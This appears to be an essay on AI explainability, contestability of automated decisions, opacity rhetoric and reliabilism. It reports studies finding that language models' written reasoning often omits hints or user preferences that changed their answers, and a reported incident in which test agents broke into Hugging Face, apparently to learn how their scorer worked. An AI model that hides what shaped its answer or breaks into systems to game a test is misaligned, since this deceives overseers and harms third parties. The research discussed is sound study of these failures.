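They prove that many popular explanations fail this test unless we already know that the program is simple in some way. The gradient, for example, describes how steeply the score rises or falls with each input at the applicant's exact position. A smooth curve can have any slope at one point and then turn in almost any direction, so we learn almost nothing about the rest of the curve from its slope there. Counterfactual explanations also fail for smooth functions, and SHAP fails for decision trees, which are programs that work through a branching series of questions.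 The explanations become informative if the developer guarantees, for example, that the score changes slowly or that the tree is shallow. The developer can also guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant.

Günther and colleagues call current explanations "meaningless" without such guarantees, which is too strong for some purposes. An applicant may learn that the bank's program would have approved them with an income of 1,200 euros and no recent defaults. That is useful if they plan to apply again with those details and the bank keeps the same program. The guarantees matter more to an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about other applicants from a few explanations.

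### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Some applicants think the bank has misjudged them, so they don't plan to change anything. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that popular explanation methods give these applicants very little help.

Freiesleben and colleagues judge the bank's decisions by its own aims and set aside whether those aims are fair. By this standard, a refusal can be wrong in two ways. Either the applicant would have repaid, or the program's estimate of risk differs from the risk that the applicant's true details support by enough to put the applicant on the wrong side of the threshold. An explanation of the program doesn't include the true risk, so people have to compare the explanation with their own ideas about who should get a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three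 such comparisons and assume for the sake of argument that people's ideas are right.

The first idea is that similar people should get the same decision. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who earns 1,190 euros, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have accepted the same person with 1,200. If these two cases should be treated alike, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. The idea also has exceptions, since a bank can properly refuse a seventeen-year-old and lend to an otherwise identical eighteen-year-old. Any threshold will separate some people who are almost alike.

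Another idea is that certain changes to an application should only ever help or only ever hurt. LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems backwards. If it is, the program's estimate must be wrong for this applicant or similar ones, though the error may be too small to change any decision or may affect only other people.

The third comparison uses Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the program nearly always makes the same decision about similar people. The program might refuse nearly everyone who meets these conditions, even people whose salary seems a sufficient reason to lend. Such a conflict shows that at least one decision among these similar cases is wrong, but again not necessarily this applicant's.

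Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, conflicts of these kinds imply an error nearby. They also give counterexamples in which the decision at hand is still correct. Most programs make errors somewhere, so a nearby error is weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong.

They propose three better kinds of evidence. One is an error in the data, such as a stranger's defaults in a person's credit file. Another is a relevant fact that the program never considered, such as the dated drafts a student accused of cheating might produce. The third is disagreement about an individual among programs that are equally accurate overall. These disagreements can arise from arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers it starts from.

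Suppose a bank trains 100 such programs, and 70 of them would refuse an applicant while 30 would accept. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong, and if acceptance is correct, 70 are wrong. We don't know which is correct, but in either case a program picked at random had at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

P(wrong) ≥ min(share that refuse, share that accept)

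The applicant can use this to show that the decision was less certain than it appears from a single score. It does not prove that the refusal was wrong, and a bank could reply that 70 of the 100 programs support it. Agreement among the programs does not prove that a decision was right either. If all 100 were trained on the same misleading records, they may all make the same mistake, and the formula would then give a lower bound of zero.

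The argument covers only three explanation methods, although Freiesleben and colleagues expect it to hold for others. It also allows that explanations can help people find evidence, as when an attribution that lists two defaults prompts an applicant to check the credit file. A counterfactual explanation might not do so. If a higher income alone would have been enough for approval, the explanation could mention income and omit the defaults. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise finds counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. It proposes letting people affected by a decision test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this, and Babic and colleagues suggest something similar for medicine. The applicant could then remove the stranger's defaults, leave everything else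 unchanged, and see whether the program would have approved the loan.

### Language models' accounts of themselves

These methods may still be needed even when a language model can explain its answer in ordinary words, because the explanation comes from the same opaque process as the answer and may not describe that process.

The clearest example comes from research by Lindsey and colleagues, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises. They examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found several paths running in parallel. One path roughly estimates the answer, another works out its last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations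 people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

The school method does prove that the answer is 95, so the model gave a good epistemic justification but a false explanation. This does no harm in arithmetic, where anyone can check the proof. It would matter more if an applicant's name led a model to recommend refusing a loan, and the model then gave a sensible justification based on income.

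Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may be more faithful than an account given afterwards because it comes first and can affect the answer, but Anthropic's results are mixed. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal features for the intermediate step in its written reasoning, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote out a calculation that they could find no evidence of inside the model. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. The researchers' method captures only part of the computation, so they could have missed the cosine calculation, but the backward steps are positive evidence that Claude used a different process from the one it wrote out.

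Researchers can also test written reasoning without looking inside the model. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning is complete.

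Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent of those attributed to a Stanford professor, and 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own answer in an earlier conversation.

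These percentages depend on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's version, nearly twice its earlier result. Young thinks more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may all have contributed. Two ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. The figures are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for measuring how faithful a model is in general. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) makes such a comparison and finds that reasoning models mention influential cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

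Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords related to the hints. The keywords appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Someone who receives only the final answer may therefore see no sign of an influence that is plain in the reasoning.

Hints in exam questions are an artificial test, since a model at work is more likely to be influenced by emails or documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with public weights on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also gave each model information about the user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. This information appeared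 in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. Among the answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came through a tool, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them state it more often. Gema and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning. With a second judge, measured disclosure rates were higher for every model, but the main pattern was the same.

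How much this matters depends on how often the answers follow the preference at all. Gema and colleagues calculate

silent adoption = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those with a stated decision)

If half of all answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those come with a stated decision, a fifth of all answers follow the preference without a stated decision (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). Some of these answers might have been the same without the information, so the figure does not measure how many answers the information changed.

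Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. If the applicant's name appears in it as a reason for refusal, the bank should investigate, but the bank can't conclude from the name's absence that it had no effect. Hint tests don't remove this uncertainty, because researchers can only look for influences they thought to plant.

### What explanations do to trust

Explanations affect the people who receive them, whether or not they are faithful. The UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. All then gave ratings on seven-point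 scales.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable (cognitive trust) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process (affective trust) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These effects are substantial, although the press release's title overstates them. If the scales ran from 1 to 7, their midpoint was 4. With an explanation, people's average cognitive trust was only slightly above the midpoint, their affective trust was below it, and they still leaned towards appealing.

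The study could not show that the extra trust was deserved, because the ruling was imaginary and the AI's recommendation was neither right nor wrong. To find out whether explanations help people trust the right decisions, researchers would have to include both sound and mistaken rulings and check whether explanations lower the intention to appeal only for the sound ones. If explanations lower it equally for both, they will also discourage appeals that ought to succeed.

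The two kinds of explanation had similar effects on appeals, which gives some reason for concern. A general description of how the AI works doesn't explain what decided the losing party's own case, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80, compared with 0.93 for an explanation of the recommendation itself. In the researchers' analysis, perceived respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanation and trust, so people seem to have responded largely to the court's effort to explain. Courts should treat people with respect, but an institution can convey respect with an explanation that has little content or is false.

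### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Doctors who use a diagnostic program need to trust it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation helps them do this only if it tends to look different in the two cases. There is some evidence that explanations and simple models can worsen people's judgment. According to Krishna and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can leave people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. Lakkaraju and Bastani studied whether misleading explanations could fool experts into deploying a racially biased model. Babic and colleagues worry that a deceptively simple explanation makes doctors overconfident, especially since people already tend to defer too much to automated systems.

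This harm is easy to miss if we look only at overall accuracy. Suppose a program advises doctors on 100 cases, each with two possible diagnoses, and is right in 80 of them. Whether the advice is right or wrong, doctors accept 70 per cent of it without explanations and 90 per cent with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 72 |
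| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct diagnoses, out of 100 | 62 | 74 |

In this invented example, explanations raise the number of correct diagnoses by 12 while doctors catch fewer of the program's errors. The explanations have only made doctors more likely to follow the program's advice, without helping them tell good advice from bad. If the doctors had always followed it, they would have made 80 correct diagnoses. If the program were right less than half the time, the same increase in compliance would reduce accuracy. An experiment on explanations should therefore report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

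### The case for approximations

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, responds to the objection that post hoc explanations only approximate a black box's reasoning. It argues that even approximations can improve users' functional understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate, and help clinicians justify the decisions they make with these systems.

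An approximation can give people a functional understanding of a system by teaching them how it responds, without showing them its inner workings. For the two-input credit scorer, the plain sum got every score wrong but predicted every decision correctly at a threshold of 0.5. Scientists also learn from models they know are false in detail, such as frictionless surfaces. They can do this safely because they know roughly when friction matters. Users of a post hoc explanation need similar knowledge, and developers can provide some of it by comparing the approximation with the program on new cases and reporting how often and where the two differ. Babic and colleagues rightly note that this doesn't guarantee the two will agree on every future input, but a measured error rate is much better than a general assurance that the system is explainable.

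Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations make clinical teams more accurate, and the results may vary with the program, the explanation and the clinicians. Even if accuracy improves, the clinicians may not have become any better at spotting errors, as the calculation above shows.

An explanation can help people judge a decision by showing them where to look for evidence. Suppose it marks one region of a chest scan as the main source of a program's warning. A radiologist who looks there may find a tumour, or only a label that the hospital prints on the scans of its sickest patients. This finding is evidence for or against the warning. If the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it misidentifies what led to the warning, the radiologist may see healthy tissue in the marked region and dismiss a correct warning about a tumour somewhere else.

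## Why is opacity described as mystery, and what does that do to people's judgement?

People usually hear about opaque systems in headlines and speeches long before anyone explains an output to them. This public talk often presents the systems as mysteries, and it tends to run together three claims:

- Nobody can trace this output in full.
- Nobody knows how such systems work.
- The system is beyond human criticism or control.

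The claim about tracing is true of today's large language models. But developers know their design and researchers can identify some of the representations inside, so it is an exaggeration to say that nobody knows how they work. People can also criticize and control a system without a full trace. A loan applicant whose credit file contains a stranger's defaults can show that the refusal was a mistake without tracing anything, and the bank can stop using the program tomorrow. People do sometimes lose control of AI systems, but the evidence for that has to come from what the systems did, not from their opacity alone.

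### How speakers slide from one claim to another

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei writes that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Because Amodei runs Anthropic, a reader could easily conclude that the makers know nothing. A few lines later he makes a narrower, accurate claim that when a system summarises a financial document, developers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others. In a footnote, he adds that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and he compares AI systems to economies and snowflakes, which we understand in principle but not in detail.

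Towards the end of his essay, Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how powerful future systems work. He has already reported that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its models, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts, which is very little but more than nothing.

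People who passed the essay on dropped its qualifications. A blog reprinted it on 8 May 2025 under the headline *Anthropic CEO: We Really Don't Know How AI Works*. In *Anthropic CEO: We Must Understand AI Models Before 2027*, AiNews.com reported that Amodei had challenged the industry to "crack the mystery of how AI models work" before the models become too powerful for people to control. That sentence links not knowing how models work to losing control of them. The headline also presents 2027 as a deadline, but in the essay it is Anthropic's own target for reliably detecting most problems in models.

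Amodei's claim about control concerns the industry. He calls the progress of the technology "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", though he adds that people can steer it. Those forces are presumably decisions by companies, investors and governments, which are not opaque in the way a neural network is. In September 2026 he published a plan for developing AI at a "balanced rate", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can slow it down.

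British politicians have done the same. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, heard from campaigners on surveillance and privacy during its inquiry into AI. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), Lord Alton linked its work to warnings by Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton about "existential threats". Those warnings may be right, but they have little to do with whether someone can find out that a program helped to refuse them a benefit.

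The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee found AI systems "often opaque" and people frequently unaware of AI that affects them. Both findings are accurate, and telling people would remedy the second. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, its chair, Alex Sobel, said that AI's impact is "hard to accurately predict". That is also true, but it is a claim about society, and it would still be true if we had a complete diagram of every model.

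A second summary on Mondaq lists the committee's concerns, which include language models whose behaviour "cannot be fully understood or predicted" and, under a separate heading, risks spreading "beyond human control". The evidence for the second concern is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a real failure of control, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was able to investigate it. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. Investigators could learn this from the agents' behaviour and messages without a full account of the computation inside the models. The committee's own proposals, which include prior approval for high-risk systems and a regulator with power to punish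 breaches, also rest on the assumption that people can control AI if the law lets them.

News reports can make separate problems seem connected just by placing them side by side. LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* reports the committee's findings about privacy and redress, then turns to Amodei's worry that within six to twelve months an AI could lead a swarm that takes over the entire internet. These problems need separate remedies, since giving people the right to be told about automated decisions and to appeal them would not contain a swarm.

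Some writers use the language of mystery to describe a feeling. In *We Aren't Ready to Live in a World of Algorithmic Enchantment* (2025), the political scientist José Marichal describes the vertigo people feel when AI-generated video makes them doubt what is real: "It is as if we are unleashing forces we don't quite understand." By writing "as if", he presents this as an impression rather than a fact. He concludes that policymakers should rely less on an assumption of rational debate and more on storytelling. Storytelling might help them reach a frightened public, but an applicant judged on the wrong credit file needs someone to check the facts.

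### Enchanted determinism

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) argue that talk of magic serves the people who build deep learning systems, which use many-layered neural networks to learn from data. The title phrase refers to talk that presents these systems as magical and beyond present science, yet able to detect patterns that reveal people's identities, emotions and characters. Claims of superhuman accuracy give the systems authority. The lack of an explanation makes their classifications hard to dispute, and when a system causes harm, its makers can say they could not have known.

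Campolo and Crawford start from the sociologist Max Weber, who called the modern world disenchanted, meaning that people no longer believe in mysterious forces and think they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning doesn't fit this description well, because it consists entirely of calculation and yet experts can't fully explain why it works so well. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it "still a kind of magic". They distinguish such talk from ordinary marketing hype, which covers up a product's failings, whereas enchantment sets in when a system succeeds, at least by the measures its builders chose.

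Comparing a technique to magic can also weaken its authority. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus likened AI research to alchemy to attack its overconfidence, and researchers at Google have more recently used the words "alchemy" and "magic spells" to criticise their own field.

One of Campolo and Crawford's cases is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reporter for *Wired* called one of its moves beautiful and wrote that no human would have made it. Campolo and Crawford respond that the program had trained on a huge number of past games and was doing mathematical optimisation. They slightly overstate this when they write that it analysed every possible move. Go has far too many continuations for that, so AlphaGo looked ahead along a selection of them. Their point about the awe is fair, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won, so people had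 good grounds for thinking that AlphaGo played better than Lee even if nobody could fully explain the move.

Their other main example supports their argument better. In 2018, Wang and Kosinski published a study in which a program guessed sexual orientation from photographs on an American dating site, all of white people. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 scores, which a simpler statistical model used to classify the face. They reported accuracy of 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges recruited online. They could not say exactly what the program was responding to, but suggested that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive, and that hormones before birth might explain the link.

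Anyone can find weaknesses in the claim "more accurate than humans" without looking inside the network, though the claim might silence a doubter. People choose and pose their photographs for a dating site, so the program may be using presentation instead of anatomy. A highly accurate program can also make many mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program is right about 81 per cent of gay men and 81 per cent of straight men, and that 500 men in a town of 10,000 men are gay. It would correctly flag 405 gay men and wrongly flag 1,805 straight men, so about four in five of the men it flagged would be straight. Even a perfect program would not settle whether anyone should classify people this way, which Campolo and Crawford rightly treat as a separate question.

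Their ability to make such criticisms counts against the strongest reading of their thesis, which is that enchantment puts systems beyond the reach of critics. Their evidence, which consists of quotations and cases, shows that scientists and journalists talk in this way, but it doesn't measure how often they do or whether any company has escaped blame as a result. Opacity can protect a company even when everyone describes its product in plain terms. According to Mondaq, the parliamentary committee found that the opacity and complexity of AI systems, together with the cost of a claim, make it hard for people to prove harm or find out who is legally responsible. But mystery need not be a legal excuse. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness said that existing liability legislation makes "no difference" between AI, linear regression and other statistical methods.

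Developers can reply that admitting ignorance is honest and can encourage caution. Amodei's essay supports this reply. He predicts "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027 and admits that the workings of such powerful systems are unexplained, but he concludes that people should worry about deploying them. He also accepts that opacity is a good reason to keep AI out of some high-stakes uses, and he describes specific gaps in knowledge that other researchers could try to fill.

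A speaker's proposals help show whether an admission of ignorance is an excuse. Amodei asks for more research and for laws that would make companies disclose their safety practices. He opposes requiring companies to examine their models' internals, at least for now, because the methods are too immature for a law to specify. He also wants limits on chip exports to China, and he says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. Several of these proposals suit Anthropic, which is a reason to examine them closely but does not show that his admission was insincere. An admission of ignorance works as an excuse when the speaker keeps selling the system for uses that this ignorance makes risky and accepts no duty to test it or pay for mistakes.

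### Are people more willing to use AI when it seems magical?

Campolo and Crawford's argument includes the psychological claim that mystery makes people readier to accept a system. The closest experimental evidence comes from Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. Their seven studies mostly found that people with lower AI literacy, meaning less objective knowledge about AI, were more receptive to it, meaning more inclined to use it. Most people expected the opposite. In four opinion polls, between 64 and 74 per cent predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurer said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher literacy.

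The first study compared 27 countries. For literacy, it used an index of AI "talent", built from data on job titles, programming activity and coursework. For receptivity, it used an Ipsos survey from late 2021 and averaged the percentages of people who agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier. The line that best fits the data is

receptivity = 78.7 − 8.8 × ln(literacy index)

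where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of a country's literacy index therefore goes with about 6 percentage points less agreement (8.8 × ln 2 ≈ 6.1). After adjustment for income, education and life expectancy, through the United Nations' Human Development Index, the drop is about 4 points.

This is weak evidence about individuals. The index reflects how much AI expertise a country has, but most of the people who answered the survey were not AI experts. Someone who dreads AI could also agree with one of the four statements, that AI will profoundly change their daily life.

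In each of the other six studies, the same people took a test and answered a questionnaire. Tully and colleagues wrote a 25-question test from teaching materials on AI and revised it with advice from data scientists and programmers. For a second test, they gave two chatbots a published list of 17 skills that make up AI literacy, asked for a question on each skill, and chose the better questions.

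| Participants | Questions in test | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | 25 | Willingness to use AI for written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
| 401 people online | 17 | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 people representative of the US | 25 | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
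| 1,000 people online | 17 | General openness to AI products (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 people online | 25 | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 | The same preference, on tasks that need distinctly human traits (1 to 7) | −0.12 |
| | | The same preference, on tasks that don't | +0.08 |

These differences are modest. In the sample representative of the US, someone with ten more correct answers would be about one point less favourable to AI on a seven-point scale. In the study of past use, the link remained after Tully and colleagues controlled for general knowledge, gender, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt new technology.

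Their explanation is that people who know little about AI find it magical. Someone who doesn't know how a program could predict whether a joke is funny may imagine it has a sense of humour, while someone who knows about pattern-matching is less impressed. In the US sample, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and those who agreed were more receptive. But the estimated path through magic accounted for only part of the link, between −0.01 and −0.03 per correct answer out of a total of −0.10, or roughly a tenth to a third. In the study of general openness, the path through magic and then awe was about as large as the whole link.

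People with lower scores rated AI as less capable and less ethical, and feared its effect on humanity more, yet they seem to have been drawn to it. This does not fit well with enchanted determinism, in which people's belief in a system's superhuman accuracy gives it authority.

Across the 26 tasks, which included recommending a romantic partner and hiring or firing employees, the link between knowing less about AI and being more receptive to it was weaker when people thought a task called for objective data. The last study tested this directly by giving each group one version of ten paired tasks. For a news outlet, for example, one group was asked about writing an opinion piece and the other about fact-checking. On tasks like fact-checking, people who knew more about AI were more receptive. Estimating the risk of default is probably closer to fact-checking than to writing an opinion piece,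 so these results give little reason to think that loan applicants who know least about AI will be the readiest to accept a score.

Tully and colleagues measured literacy but did not try to change it, so they can't show that teaching people about AI would make them less keen on it. They call for experiments on this. Careless answers could also inflate the link. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading it will do badly on the test and may give middling answers elsewhere. Middling answers would make them look like a heavy user in the study of past use, where the average was only about 1.8 out of 5. The researchers used attention checks, and the result for undergraduates held when they removed those who had failed, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the link.

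Receptivity is also different from bad judgement. None of the studies tested whether people accepted correct outputs and rejected incorrect ones, and someone who turns down good help because it no longer seems wonderful has not judged better than someone who takes it. The commercial incentive is clearer. Tully and colleagues advise companies that promoting "an aura of magic" may help to sell AI to people who know little about it, but they also say that companies should not exploit these customers. A company that follows only the first part of this advice has a reason to leave its product unexplained even when it could explain it.

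### The doctor who seems easier to understand

Research on medicine seems to point the other way, with people avoiding AI because they find it hard to understand. *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 people. Participants believed they understood a doctor's decisions better than a program's, which made them more reluctant to use the program. Much of their understanding of the doctor's decisions was illusory. When they had to explain how a doctor or a program reaches a diagnosis, their confidence that they understood it fell, and it fell further for the doctor. Most patients know as little about a dermatologist's brain as about a neural network, but because they have eyes and brains themselves, they feel they could follow how a doctor looks at a mole and recognises cancer.

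The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of understanding. Tully and colleagues tested what people knew about AI, while the medical researchers asked how well people felt they understood a decision. Somebody who fails the test can still feel comfortable with a chatbot, and knowing more about AI can include knowing exactly why a diagnosis is hard to trace. The choices also differ in risk, since asking a program for a funny story is much less risky than asking it about a mole.

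Feelings of understanding are easy to change. Cadario and colleagues found that a brief explanation of how the program works made people more willing to use it. In a trial with more than 14,000 people, a similar explanation made online advertisements for a skin-cancer app more effective. Tully and colleagues cite a related finding by Tomaino and others that customers rejected by an algorithm are less dissatisfied if they learn its overall goal.

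Campolo and Crawford concede that a surprising amount of human knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't fully put it into words. So patients who prefer a doctor to a diagnostic program only because they think they can follow the doctor's thinking have a poor reason. Patients who notice this could trust the program more or the doctor less. To decide which, they would need to know how often each gets the diagnosis right.

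## Can an output be justified when nobody can explain how it was produced?

A hospital can measure how often a diagnostic program is right without understanding how it works, by running it on patients whose illnesses doctors have already confirmed and counting the mistakes. The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine such a count often gives better grounds for belief than an explanation would. If he is right, an output can have epistemic justification even if nobody can explain how the program produced it.

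### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

London begins with the expectation that experts can give reasons for what they recommend. A structural engineer who chooses a beam can cite the load, the strength of the steel, and equations that predict fairly exactly how the bridge will behave. This explanation is good evidence that the bridge will stand because the theory behind it is nearly complete.

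Medical theory is incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism remains uncertain. Their grounds for prescribing both were that patients improved.

Other treatments had a convincing explanation but failed when researchers tested them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less extensive operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. Researchers stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancers, and died at a higher rate, than those who did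 not.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is this patchy, tested accuracy is a better ground for belief than an explanation. Choosing a less accurate program because people can follow it would mean missing diagnoses that the more accurate one would have made. Doctors' decisions can be opaque too. When doctors adjust a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses, they often go beyond what any trial has tested, and they may not be able to say what they are relying on.

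He recommends that hospitals use a program only for the specific task on which researchers have tested it, rather than trust every program with a good score. The tests should use several data sets from the kinds of places where doctors will use the program, and include trials that compare the program with current practice by measuring what happens to patients. Hospitals should then keep checking the program while they use it.

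These cases show that people can have good grounds for relying on something they can't explain. But programs are often tested differently from drugs. In a randomised trial, researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others, so they can see what the drug does. When they test a program on old records, they learn only how well its outputs match what happened to the patients, which depends partly on how doctors treated them.

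### The patients with asthma

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that estimated the risk that a patient with pneumonia would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. It did this because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them.

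Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die without it, while 10 per cent of other patients die on an ordinary ward. A program that learns from the records will estimate the risk of death at 5 per cent for asthmatic patients and 10 per cent for the others. If a hospital used these estimates to decide who could safely go home, it would send the asthmatic patients home first, and their death rate would rise towards 20 per cent.

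Caruana and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer a less accurate model that people can read. In such a model, they could see the weight on asthma and change it to fit medical knowledge.

London denies that the program was biased. It correctly predicted who is likely to die given the care that hospitals now provide, and it could help to find groups who need more care than they get. But it could not predict who would die without that care. Changing the weight on asthma would not fix this, because every patient's outcome reflects the treatment they received, including patients with conditions that nobody thought to question. London recommends stating exactly what a program predicts, testing how well it predicts that, and using it for nothing else.

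He is right that the mistake would be in how the score was used. However, the old records could not have revealed the mistake if nearly all the asthmatic patients in them had received intensive care. London says that even a simple system would learn the danger if the records contained fuller information about treatment, but they would also have to include enough asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care. A trial that sent patients home according to their scores would expose the problem, but some of them would die. Someone who knows some medicine can spot the problem without risking any lives if they learn that asthma lowers the score. So explanations can be useful for raising suspicions, even if only a test can confirm that a program is accurate.

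### Reliabilism

London's position resembles reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. Under this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. This accounts for how someone can be justified in believing that a friend is on the telephone without knowing how they recognised the voice.

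Durán and Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. In Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, their principle appears in roughly this form:

If S's belief that p at time t results from m, and m is reliable, then S's belief that p at t is justified.

Here S is a person, p is a claim about the results and m is the simulation. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the principle to algorithms in general and makes it stricter:

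S is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it.

Durán calls an algorithm reliable if it would produce true outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases, so ten correct outputs in a row do not make it reliable if they were luck. He contrasts his view with the view that people are justified in believing an output only when someone has shown them how the algorithm's internal steps led to it.

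The "only if" in his definition is too strong. If an unreliable program happens to print a correct solution to an equation, and we substitute the solution into the equation and see that it works, we are justified in believing it.

Philosophers have long questioned whether a reliable process is enough to justify a belief. In an example that Laurence BonJour published in 1980, a man has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. He suddenly believes that the president is in New York, and he is right. His belief seems irrational, even though a reliable process produced it. A doctor who follows an untested program is in much the same position, even if the program is excellent. For practical purposes, then, we need evidence that the program is reliable.

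Durán calls such evidence "reliability indicators" and sorts it into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and the use of methods with a good track record. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, failed in this respect. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to limit the harm from a software fault.

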